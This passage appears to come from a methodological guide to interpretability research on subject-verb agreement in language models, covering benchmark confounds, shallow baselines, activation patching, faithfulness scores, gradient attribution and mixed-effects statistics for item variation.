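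Nonsensical sentences may also confound the comparison. BLiMP contains sentences like *Sam ran around some glaciers*, and Warstadt and colleagues argue that this is harmless because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that oddness might interact with the grammatical contrast. Oddness is harmless if it lowers both sentences' log probabilities by the same amount. Researchers can't assume this, but they can check it by comparing the agreement gap in plausible and implausible items.

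Garden-path sentences like *Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset* depend on leaving out a comma. Adding one after *phoned* would prevent the misreading, but the comma is itself a cue, and it shifts every later word by one position. Replacing *phoned* with a verb that takes no object also prevents the misreading, and it leaves the length unchanged if both verbs are single tokens. The safest course is to vary both the comma and the verb, as Futrell and colleagues did.

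A model may have memorised what follows *The key to the cabinets* from its training data, since the phrase has appeared in papers for decades. It could also learn *cabinets are* from attraction errors that people make in that data, and so show attraction without ever confusing the two nouns. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that can look up strings of any length in a trillion-token corpus within milliseconds. If the training text is public, researchers can use such a tool to count both test sentences and typical errors. A count of zero rules out verbatim copying, but the model may still have seen close paraphrases.

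### Shallow baselines

An n-gram model extends the bigram model by predicting each word from the previous few, so any test item it gets right can be solved without grammar. Warstadt and colleagues trained a 5-gram model on 3.1 billion tokens of news text. It scored 61.2 percent on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50 percent, and 60.3 percent on the subject-verb agreement sets.

The average of 60.3 percent combines two very different results. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that in four of the six agreement sets the verb directly follows the subject, and there the 5-gram model was only slightly worse than the neural networks. In the two sets with attractors, it scored far below chance. Success on the adjacent sets is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. The attractor sets are more useful because local word statistics in them favour the wrong answer.

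Other benchmarks give similar averages. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual set about words such as *ever* and *any* that need a licensing context like negation, reports 63.2 percent for its n-gram baseline. Yang and colleagues tested whether models prefer *When do you wanna laugh?* to the ungrammatical *Who do you wanna laugh?* After training on 10 million words with no direct examples of the rule, a transformer scored 77.7 percent, but a 5-gram model scored 77.4, so the transformer's score alone doesn't show that it learned the rule. With 50 million words, the transformer led by 84.9 to 74.6 percent.

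A baseline that scores at chance does not prove that a test set is free of shortcuts, because each baseline detects only certain ones. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also examined Zorro, a benchmark like BLiMP with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. On its sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject, such as *the lie on the foot is flat*, their 5-gram model scored exactly 50 percent, but a rule that chooses a plural verb whenever the second word ends in *s* scored 98.4 percent.

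They wrote a simple rule of this sort tailored to each set in both benchmarks, and the rules averaged 93.97 percent on Zorro and 84.35 percent on BLiMP. They do not claim that language models use such rules. But the result shows that high scores are possible without grammar, so a high score alone does not show that a model uses grammar. They note that making the verb agree with the leftmost noun would suffice for BLiMP's two attractor sets, but the rules they ran on those sets did not look for that noun and scored only 50 to 56 percent.

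Studies of internal activations need their own baselines. In *Decoding Probing*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell good BLiMP sentences from bad ones using the activations of GPT-2 XL. As a baseline, they gave the classifier the average of fixed word vectors, which carries no information about word order. This baseline still scored above 0.9 out of 1 on 26 of the 67 sets, and they excluded those 26 from their analysis of layers. Such a classifier can succeed wherever a particular word tends to mark the bad sentence.

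*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) shows how much the choice of contrast matters. Lee and colleagues trained probes on activations at the verb to detect whether it fits the roles of the nouns around it. In one condition, the pairs differed in the form of the verb, as in *The hearty meal was devoured* and *The hearty meal was devouring*. The probes were nearly perfect in every model, but distinguishing *-ed* from *-ing* was enough to succeed. In another condition, the pairs used the same words in a different order, as in *which customer the waitress served* and *which waitress the customer served*. Probes on the smallest GPT-2 were barely above chance, and those on a larger one reached about 70 percent. The researchers also kept each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets, so a probe could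 not succeed by matching a test sentence to its partner in the training set.

An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline. *Information Retrieval for ZeroSpeech 2021* (2021) reports that a trained LSTM scored 53 percent on a version of BLiMP with synthesised speech, while one with random weights scored 52.9 percent. The best entry in the ZeroSpeech 2021 competition scored 54 percent.

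### What patching requires

A pair like *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim* can be used to measure behaviour, but not to patch the subject's number. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so every activation that feeds the choice of verb is identical too. Patching requires two sentences with different subjects and the correct verb for each, as in the pairs that Arora and colleagues kept.

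The change should also replace one ordinary word with another. Some researchers instead corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to a word's vector. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* presents evidence that this noise pushes the model's internal activity outside its normal range, while swapping in a matched word does not.

Suppose that a researcher drafts this pair, to be followed by *howls* or *howl*, for a model whose tokeniser splits *wolves* in two:

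| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | This | wolf | near | the | cabins | |
| Plural | These | wol | ves | near | the | cabins |

Because *wolves* is split into two tokens, patching position 3 would put its second half where *near* belongs, and the model predicts the verb at position 5 in one version and position 6 in the other. Even if the tokens were aligned, *this* and *these* also mark the number, so patching *wolf* alone might have little effect. The model could also identify the subject by plausibility, since cabins don't howl.

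A better pair is *The dog near the cats* and *The dogs near the cats*, followed by *is* or *are*. *The* works with both singular and plural nouns, and either noun could be the subject of *is* or *are*. *Dog*, *dogs* and *cats* are single tokens in some current models, including Qwen3-VL. In those models, both versions have five tokens and differ only at position 2. The researcher should add the same two sentences with *cat* in place of *cats*, and some in which the subject isn't the first noun.

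The noun must keep its meaning when its number changes. *The glass* and *The glasses* align perfectly, but the plural may refer to spectacles, so patching would capture more than the difference in number.

When paired prompts differ in length, the usual solution is to discard the pair, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps prompts of unequal length by matching their section headings and interpolating the positions in between. That seems reasonable for long prompts with a fixed layout, but a five-word phrase has no headings to match, and an error of one position means patching the wrong word.

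The pair should also allow patching in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching clean activations into the corrupted run can give very different results from patching corrupted activations into the clean run. The first tests whether a component is sufficient, and the second tests whether it is necessary. With *dog* and *dogs*, either sentence can serve as the clean one.

### Invented nouns

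Careful matching cannot remove everything a model has learned about *dog* and *dogs* from billions of sentences. Warstadt and colleagues therefore suggest testing agreement on invented words. Psychologists have tested children with invented words since Jean Berko's experiments with *wug* in 1958. This is awkward with text alone, because a sentence that teaches the model a new plural noun usually contains a plural verb or a word like *these*.

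In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) avoided this problem by using pictures. They used the 2-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, and added two new tokens to its vocabulary, written here as *wug* and *wugs*. The model had no access to the spelling, so it could not use the final *s*. The vectors for both tokens started as random noise around the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals. Training changed only these two vectors.

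In the picture condition, the model received captions such as *Look at the wug* with an image of one creature, and *Look at the wugs* with an image of two. Only the pictures showed which form was singular and which was plural. In the text condition, phrases like *One wug* and *Several wugs* indicated the number without pictures. Each noun had 15 training examples, and Studdiford and Misra repeated the training 50 times from different starting values. Because the original *wug* and its drawing are probably in the model's training data, they had an image generator draw an imaginary "snarple" instead.

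They tested agreement on 2,800 pairs, 700 for each number of attractors from zero to three. Both models scored above chance in both conditions at every number of attractors, but they did worse than with real nouns, and their accuracy fell as attractors were added. The smaller model averaged 74.4 percent after training on snarples, 67.4 percent with a different creature, and 69.5 percent with pink blobs.

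Before adding the invented nouns, Studdiford and Misra used four methods to find places inside the model where an intervention could switch the verb's number in sentences with real nouns. The same interventions worked on the invented nouns. Whether the model had learned a noun from pictures or text made no significant difference (p = 0.65).

The estimate is also fairly precise. The difference was −0.07 on a log-odds scale, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.36 to 0.22, while the interventions had effects of up to several units. The one exception came in a repeat with four more pairs of vectors, where one of the four methods worked less well for nouns learned from pictures when there were attractors.

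The experiment is strong evidence that agreement in these models does not depend entirely on memorised combinations of noun and verb, but it does not show that they identify the grammatical subject. Every test sentence began with *The [adjective] [noun]*, followed by any attractor phrases and then the verb. The subject was always the first noun, so a model that simply made the verb agree with the first noun would pass. Errors on new nouns are also harder to interpret than errors on real ones, because the model may have learned the new noun poorly.

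### Templates and natural text

A template can produce thousands of controlled sentences, but they all have the same structure, so a circuit found on them may be specific to that template. Natural text is more varied but contains few of the sentences researchers need. Linzen reports that only 0.25 percent of subject-verb dependencies in Wikipedia have three or more attractors. Finding rare constructions automatically requires a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, and parsers are least reliable on the complicated sentences researchers are looking for.

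Writing varied sentences by hand is a compromise. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a collection of 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a textbook, with eight plausible, hand-written sentences for each. But when they tested models on it, one that sees only three words at a time did about as well as neural networks trained on small amounts of text, once they adjusted its scores for word frequency and sentence length. Experiments with carefully written sentences therefore still need baselines.

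The choice of template also affects how hard a test is. Yang and colleagues compared their sentences with three other template-based benchmarks that cover some of the same constructions. Models improved similarly on all of them as training data increased, but their accuracy with the same amount of data differed between benchmarks. A difference between two conditions in the same set is therefore more trustworthy than an absolute score. To test a claim about a circuit, it seems best to find the circuit on template sentences, where patching is possible, and then ablate it on natural sentences, since ablation doesn't require aligned pairs.

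### Keeping only the sentences the model gets right

Before looking for a circuit, researchers often discard the sentences on which the model chooses the wrong verb, as in a comparison of agreement across 29 languages. They do so because they often report patching results as the fraction of the correct preference that a patch restores, and this fraction is meaningless if the model had no correct preference.

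In attraction experiments, though, the wrong answers are what the researcher is studying. Suppose an experiment has ten items with singular subjects. With a singular second noun, the agreement gap is 4 bits in all ten. With a plural attractor, it is 2 bits in six items and −1 bit in the other four, where the model prefers *are*. The average gap with an attractor is 0.8 bits, so attraction reduces the gap by 3.2 bits, and the error rate is 40 percent. If the researcher keeps only correct answers, the error rate falls to zero and the reduction shrinks to 2 bits. The attractor condition also now has six items and the control condition ten, so the conditions no longer have the same words. If the errors came from a component that copies the number of the nearest noun, the researcher would be searching for a circuit without the sentences where that component mattered most.

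To check that the model can handle the words without selecting on the result, a researcher can keep an item if the model chooses the right verb when both nouns have the same number, and then keep all four versions of it, including any the model gets wrong. The agreement gap, unlike the fraction restored, is meaningful for wrong answers too. The four failures in the example are then good cases to patch to find which component has to change before the model prefers *is* again.

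## Measuring behaviour and intervening on the same sentences

Researchers judge a patch or an ablation by its effect on the model's output, so they first need a measure of that output. The choice of measure matters because a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent between step 2,000 and the end of training, while its average agreement gap rose from 3.21 to 3.48. The errors at the end were in sentences whose attractor differed in number from the subject. Presumably the model had become more confident about the other sentences.

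### Measures of behaviour

Accuracy suits a claim about whether a model can do a task at all. The strict version counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both. Early in training, the Pythia models always preferred singular verbs. They scored below 2 percent by this rule, but would have scored 50 percent if each sentence had counted separately. But accuracy changes only when a preference flips, so it stays the same if an ablation shrinks the gap from 4 bits to 0.1.

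The agreement gap does reflect that change, so it suits claims that a component carries grammatical number. But if an ablation makes *is* and *are* both a thousand times less probable, the gap stays the same even though the model no longer predicts either verb. Reporting the summed probability of the two forms alongside the gap reveals this kind of damage.

Surprisal combines uncertainty about whether either verb form will come next with uncertainty about which one. In the opening example, *is* had a surprisal of 3 bits, about 2.7 from the first kind of uncertainty and only 0.3 from the second. A change in surprisal is therefore weak evidence about number. Surprisal is better for comparisons with reading times and for garden-path sentences, where there may be no single wrong word to compare with the right one.

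Researchers have to ask a model questions to test claims about its final interpretation of a sentence. In *After the politician signed the bill was...*, high surprisal at *was* shows that the model gave a low probability to a new clause there, but not whether its final interpretation still has the politician signing the bill.

### Asking the model for a judgement

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, asked models which of two sentences was grammatically correct and compared the answers with the probabilities that the same models assigned. The answers were generally a worse guide to what the models had learned. They agreed less with the probabilities as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction.

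Later models answer such questions better, but their answers and their probabilities are still not interchangeable measures. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models and found high accuracy with both measures. However, a model's answers did not predict its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

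A claim about how a model predicts verbs needs to be tested on verb probabilities rather than prompted answers. To answer a prompt, the model has to understand the question, compare the sentences and choose a label such as "A" or "B", and it may be biased towards one label. The prompt also already contains both verbs, so the model doesn't have to carry the subject's number forward to predict one. A head may therefore be essential for predicting the next verb even if ablating it leaves the prompted answers unchanged.

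### Scoring an intervention

Take *The key to the cabinets* as the base sentence and *The keys to the cabinets* as the source. Let G be log P(*is*) − log P(*are*) in every run, so that G is positive for the base and negative for the source if the model gets both right. For a component, or a set of components, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* defines

necessity = (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base

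sufficiency = (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source)

Both interventions take place while the model processes the base sentence. The ablation replaces the component's activation with its mean over many sentences, and the patch replaces it with the activation from the source sentence. Many papers call the second formula the fraction recovered and write it as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where the corrupted run is the base and the clean run is the source.

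The invented head H from earlier adds 3 to the log-odds of *is* after a singular subject and subtracts 3 after a plural one. For *The key to the cabinets*, G is 2.5. Patching in H's output from the source lowers G by 6 to −3.5, which is the source's own value, so sufficiency is 6/6, or 100 percent. Mean ablation lowers G by 3 to −0.5, so necessity is 3/2.5, or 120 percent. For *The key to the cabinet*, mean ablation lowers G from 4.5 to 1.5, so necessity is 3/4.5, or 67 percent. The raw change should appear next to any percentage, because H contributes 3 units in both sentences and the two necessity scores differ only in their denominators.

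These scores have no standard names. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measures necessity with the same swap that the Pythia study uses to measure sufficiency. Both names are defensible, because swapping H's output removes a singular signal and supplies a plural one. A reader comparing two papers has to check which activation went into which run.

Faithfulness applies to a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and calculates

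faithfulness = (G_circuit − G_empty) / (G_full − G_empty),

where G_empty is the gap with every component ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also report completeness, which is the same fraction after ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If both are high, the circuit can produce the behaviour, but so can the rest of the model.

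All these scores depend on what replaces the ablated activation. Setting activations to zero removes constants that have nothing to do with number, and Arora and colleagues warn that it may also push activations outside the model's normal range. Replacing activations with their mean keeps such constants, but the sentences used to calculate the mean must be balanced. If three quarters of them had singular subjects, H's mean output would still favour singular verbs by 1.5. Ablating H would then change the gap by 1.5 after singular subjects and 4.5 after plural ones, although H matters equally for both.

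Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another sentence, which keeps the activation realistic. But if the other sentence has a subject of the opposite number, the replacement reverses H's signal instead of removing it, and the gap falls by 6 instead of 3. For a claim about number, swapping activations between matched sentences seems best, since it changes little else. Mean ablation is better for finding out how the model behaves without the signal.

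### Faithfulness in each condition

Suppose a model has an average gap of 4.0 when the attractor matches the subject in number and 2.0 when it does not. Attraction therefore costs it 2.0. Suppose also that ablating every component brings both gaps to zero. Here are three circuits that a researcher might find, with the faithfulness of each in brackets:

| | Matching attractor | Mismatching attractor | Cost of attraction | Overall faithfulness |
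|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | |
| Circuit A | 3.9 (98%) | 0.9 (45%) | 3.0 | 80% |
| Circuit B | 3.2 (80%) | 1.6 (80%) | 1.6 | 80% |
| Circuit C | 3.0 (75%) | 3.0 (150%) | 0 | 100% |

Circuits A and B have the same overall score, but A lacks something that helps the full model resist a mismatching attractor, while B is somewhat weak everywhere. A's overall score is 80 percent, rather than the 71 percent average of its two percentages, because the formula divides one average gap by another. This gives more weight to sentences with large gaps, which are usually the easy ones.

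Circuit C has a perfect overall score but shows no attraction, so it cannot explain why the full model makes attraction errors. This is visible only when the results are reported separately for each condition.

Scores above 100 percent are common enough that benchmarks need a policy on them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that measured faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and summarised the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a circuit scores better if it outdoes the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model counts against the circuit. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining a model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. Attraction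 is one such behaviour, but CMD calculated from the overall scores would still miss the problem with circuit C.

The mix of sentences also matters. Arora and colleagues plotted faithfulness on an agreement benchmark, averaged over four templates. In two of these, with beginnings like *The parents* and *The athlete that the managers*, the noun right before the verb is its subject, so a circuit that copied the number of the nearest noun could succeed on both.

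### Finding candidates with gradients

Patching every component separately is slow. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, one evaluation of necessity or sufficiency took one to two seconds. Pythia-1b has 131,072 MLP neurons at each position, so testing every neuron at a single position would take one and a half to three days for each score. A gradient method scored them all in about 40 seconds.

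The simplest such method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how much the gap changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = (activation on base − activation on source) × gradient of G

This assumes that the effect of a change is proportional to its size. Suppose a later step in the model adds 3 to the gap for each unit of a neuron's activation up to 1, and adds nothing for activation above 1. The activation is 2 on the base and 0 on the source, so patching the neuron would lower the gap by 3. But at an activation of 2 a small change has no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero.

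Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient is 3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer, 3. The method requires one backward pass through the model for each point, and Arora and colleagues used ten points.

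Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. In that pass, it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the factor the step applied in the forward pass on the same input. In the example, the later step turned an activation of 2 into a contribution of 3, so the factor is 1.5 and the estimate is again 3. Using RelP, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on agreement. They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs per template and evaluated them on 40 others.

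RelP can miss components that matter for syntax because it holds the attention weights fixed. A component's score therefore leaves out its effect on where heads attend. A neuron that marks *key* as the subject, so that a later head attends to that word, could be essential for agreement and still score zero.

Gradient scores, like exact patching of one component at a time, can also rank a circuit's main components below their backups. In GPT-2's circuit for choosing the right name in sentences like *After Ann and Bob sat down, Bob handed a drink to*, some backup heads take over if a researcher ablates the main ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main heads lowered the preference for the right name by only 0.14, while patching the backups lowered it by 0.74. When they also held some later components at their original values, so that those could not compensate, patching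 the main heads lowered the preference by 1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backups.

High-scoring components are thus only candidates. The Pythia study checked its ranking against integrated gradients, and the two agreed on 44 of the top 50 neurons, but it still ablated and patched the neurons before calling them a circuit. Researchers should test candidates both together and separately, on sentences not used in the ranking. Some scores are also unstable. According to Arad and colleagues, certain connections score positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, and one team improved its circuits by filtering out those connections.

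In the same competition, attribution patching on GPT-2's name task got a CMD of 0.03 (0 is best) when it replaced activations with those from a matched sentence, and 0.29 when it replaced them with means. A random ranking got 0.75. The final test also replaced activations with those from matched sentences, so the matched-sentence version may have benefited from using the same intervention as the test.

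### Heads, neurons, features and directions

The right model component to intervene on depends on the claim. Attention heads suit claims about moving information between words, and splitting them further can help. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe one part of a head that determines where it attends and another that determines what it copies. Suppose that changing *cabinet* to *cabinets* alters a head's output. The head may now attend more to the second noun, or it may have attended there all along and now copy different information. Patching only the attention weights would distinguish the two explanations.

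MLP neurons are suitable for testing claims that part of a model detects a plural noun or promotes a plural verb. Arora and colleagues recently found that neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement could be as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which supports using neurons. Many researchers had avoided them for years because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, and had trained sparse autoencoders to find cleaner units. Much of the neurons' earlier disadvantage came from measuring the MLP's output vector instead of the activations of the neurons inside it, which made the circuits about 100 times larger.

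*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. This estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output. It finds that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

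One neuron promotes *John* both in text about the Gospel writer and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention *John*. A researcher who labels a neuron a "plural detector" based only on the text that activates it could similarly miss its effect on the model's output, and should also check which verbs it promotes.

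It is less clear how few neurons matter at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A reply that tested 23 models, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found that larger models need more neurons for each word, but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Neither result is strong evidence about agreement with attractors, which is too rare in ordinary text to affect average loss much.

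Researchers can still use sparse autoencoder features when no small set of neurons has a clear role. But the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the part it misses may encode grammatical number. Arora and colleagues therefore let circuits include this error as a unit. If a circuit works only with the error included, its named features do not fully explain the behaviour.

Number may also correspond to a direction in the activations that matches no single neuron or feature. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction. If u is a vector of length 1, and h_base and h_source are a component's activations on the two sentences, DAS replaces the base activation with

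h_base + (u · h_source − u · h_base) u.

This replaces the activation's component along u with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. Training adjusts u until the swap makes the model choose the source's verb as reliably as possible. In 2024, the CausalGym benchmark compared several ways of finding a single direction, and DAS had the strongest effect on the output.

That success partly reflects the method, because DAS is trained on the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It may find a direction that changes the verb through a pathway the model does not normally use. Researchers should therefore test the direction on new nouns and templates, then swap everything except that direction. In the Pythia study, swapping the other 255 dimensions of one head barely affected agreement, which is good evidence that the head's number signal lies along the direction DAS found.

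### Control interventions

If ablating 20 neurons destroys agreement, the researcher should check what happens after ablating 20 others. Random neurons are a weak control, because most components have no role in any given task. A stricter control uses neurons that are about as active as those in the circuit and come from the same layers and positions.

Patching a component's output between sentences with the same value of the variable shows whether the component carries anything else. *The dog near the cats* and *The boy near the cats* both have singular subjects, so swapping head H's output between them should leave the gap unchanged. If the gap changes, H also carries something about the noun itself. Swapping between *The dog near the cat* and *The dog near the cats* should also have no effect unless H carries the attractor's number.

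Intervening on the circuit should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. The researcher can test this on the same sentences by comparing the probabilities of *is* and *was*, which differ in tense but not in number. To test it across separate tasks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues offer a score that subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads chosen by one version of integrated gradients disrupted the target as much as removing those chosen by the best methods in four of five tasks, one of which was agreement. But its score was negative in three of the five, which means that removing those heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target.

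To check that an intervention keeps activations within their normal range, the researcher can record activations on ordinary sentences and compare them with those after the intervention, both in the altered layer and in later ones. Later layers matter because two activations that are each normal may form a combination the model never produces. Multiplying activations by a large factor is especially likely to push them outside the normal range. In a case study on state capitals, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of groups of neurons by factors between −4 and 4. A change of answer at an extreme factor shows that the neurons can influence the output, but not that they do so at their usual activation levels.

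The whole search also needs a control, because even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how convincing a circuit can look when there is nothing to find. The comparison should use raw changes in the agreement gap rather than faithfulness, because the untrained copy's gap will be close to zero and dividing by it can produce almost any number.

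## Separating real effects from effects of particular words, templates and runs

Suppose ablating head H lowers the agreement gap by an average of 2 bits over 100 sentences, all about keys and cabinets. A language model assigns the same probabilities each time it is given the same sentence, so repeating the experiment would give 2 bits again. We still wouldn't know whether the effect holds for other nouns, such as dogs and cats.

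In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that experimenters checked whether their results would hold for new participants, but often not whether they would hold for new words. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, recount his argument that words and sentences vary just as people do, so an analysis has to allfor both kinds of variation. Ignoring the variation among words became known as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In simulations that Forster and Dickinson report in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for variation among participants only, or among items only, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

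Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about cat food. A tester serves seven cats a total of 56 meals over 28 days, with one recipe each morning and another each evening. A test that treats the meals as independent gives p = 0.09, but 56 meals eaten by seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals eaten by 56 cats. Similarly, prompts that share a noun are weaker evidence about nouns in general than the same number of prompts with different nouns.

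### Random intercepts and random slopes

Items can differ both in their agreement gap before the ablation and in how much the ablation changes it. For example, ablating H might lower the gap from 6 bits to 3 for *key* and from 3 bits to 2 for *dog*. A mixed-effects model estimates both kinds of variation along with the average effect. For item i and training run r, it could be

gap = β₀ + a_i + c_r + (β₁ + b_i + d_r) × I + error,

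where I is again 0 with H intact and 1 with H ablated. The average gap with H intact is β₀, and the average effect of the ablation is β₁. These are fixed effects, which should be the same in a new experiment with new words. The random intercepts a_i and c_r allow each item and each run its own starting gap. The random slopes b_i and d_r allow each its own ablation effect. The random effects of items and runs are "crossed" because every item goes through every run.

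A model with random intercepts but no random slopes assumes that the ablation affects every item equally. It therefore counts eight prompts about keys as eight independent confirmations of the effect. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, measured the cost by simulating experiments with 24 units (these could be items) and testing for an interaction that did not exist. The tests should have given false positives 5 percent of the time:

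| Observations per unit in each condition | False positives, intercepts only | False positives, intercepts and slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 6.3% |

Collecting more data from the same units made the intercept-only model worse, because it became more confident about the quirks of those 24 units.

Barr also simulated a design with three factors. With 16 observations per condition, a model with every slope except the one for the critical interaction gave 24.1 percent false positives, more than a model with no slopes (19.7 percent). A model with only the critical slope gave 6.3 percent. For the claim that H carries the subject's number, the critical slope is the one for the interaction between the ablation and the subject's number.

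Barr and colleagues recommend including every slope that the design allows, but Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply that this can reduce power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A mixed-effects model with many slopes may also fail to converge if the data can't support it. It then seems best to drop the less important slopes and keep the critical one. If the model still doesn't converge, the researcher can average the prompts within each item and analyse the averages. With one language model and one prompt per item in each condition, a mixed-effects model is unnecessary, because the researcher can calculate the interaction for each item by subtraction and test whether the average interaction differs from zero.

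### How many independent prompts are there?

Suppose that a researcher writes 24 item sets, each with one subject noun and eight attractor phrases, and measures the effect of a patch on all 192 prompts. If the effects within a set correlate at 0.5, the effective number of independent prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 192 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) ≈ 43,

where n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each set, and ρ is the correlation. The correlation that matters is between the patching effects, since differences in the starting gap cancel in the subtraction.

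Suppose the patch changes the gap by 0.2 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 1 bit across prompts. Treating all 192 prompts as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.06 to 0.34 bits. With 43 independent prompts, the interval is about −0.10 to 0.50 bits, so the effect could be zero.

Writing more prompts for the same nouns barely helps. Even with unlimited prompts per set, the effective number could not exceed 24/0.5, or 48. Spreading the same 192 prompts over 48 sets of four would raise it to about 77.

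By the same arithmetic, an experiment with 24 sets of eight has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.43 bits. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 bits with the same probability would take about 110 sets.

All of this assumes that the sets are independent of each other. If every set uses *The [noun] near the [noun]*, the interval covers new nouns in that template but not new templates.

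### Repeating the discovery

A circuit depends on the items, the templates, the random draw of prompts, the random seed that started the model's training, and the choice of model. Each is a source of variation that a researcher can sample more than once:

1. Split the item sets into a discovery half and a test half. Splitting individual prompts would put the same noun in both halves.
2. Hold out at least one whole template, such as one with a relative clause.
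3. Run the discovery at least three times on fresh draws of discovery items, and keep the connections that appear in most runs.
4. Test the result on the test items and the held-out template. Also test each run's circuit on the other runs' items.
5. Calculate one effect per item set and plot all of them. To get an interval, resample whole sets with replacement a few thousand times, calculate the mean each time, and take the middle 95 percent.
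6. If the claim is about more than one model, repeat the whole procedure with other seeds and other models.

The plot in step 5 matters because an average effect of 1 bit could come from 1 bit in every item, or from 4 bits in a quarter of the items and nothing in the rest. In the second case, the component probably responds to something about the particular nouns in that quarter of the items.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

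Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated circuit discovery on an unusually large scale to see whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a control condition that mixed the bands in their natural proportions. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each of three draws of prompts in every combination of the five conditions and five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

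The study used ACDC, which removes connections between components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal barely changes the output. The remaining connections form a circuit. To measure the overlap between two circuits, the researchers divided the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, overlap averaged 0.385 for two samples from the same word-frequency band and 0.366 for samples from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also larger. These results alone could have led a researcher to report that models process rare and common words differently.

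Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected behaviour. They started from the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the original one. Between 87 and 93 percent of these connections were also unstable, appearing in only one of the three draws. The connections shared by at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. In those models, when activations from one band replaced those from another, the output followed the replacement as often as it did for replacements within a band.

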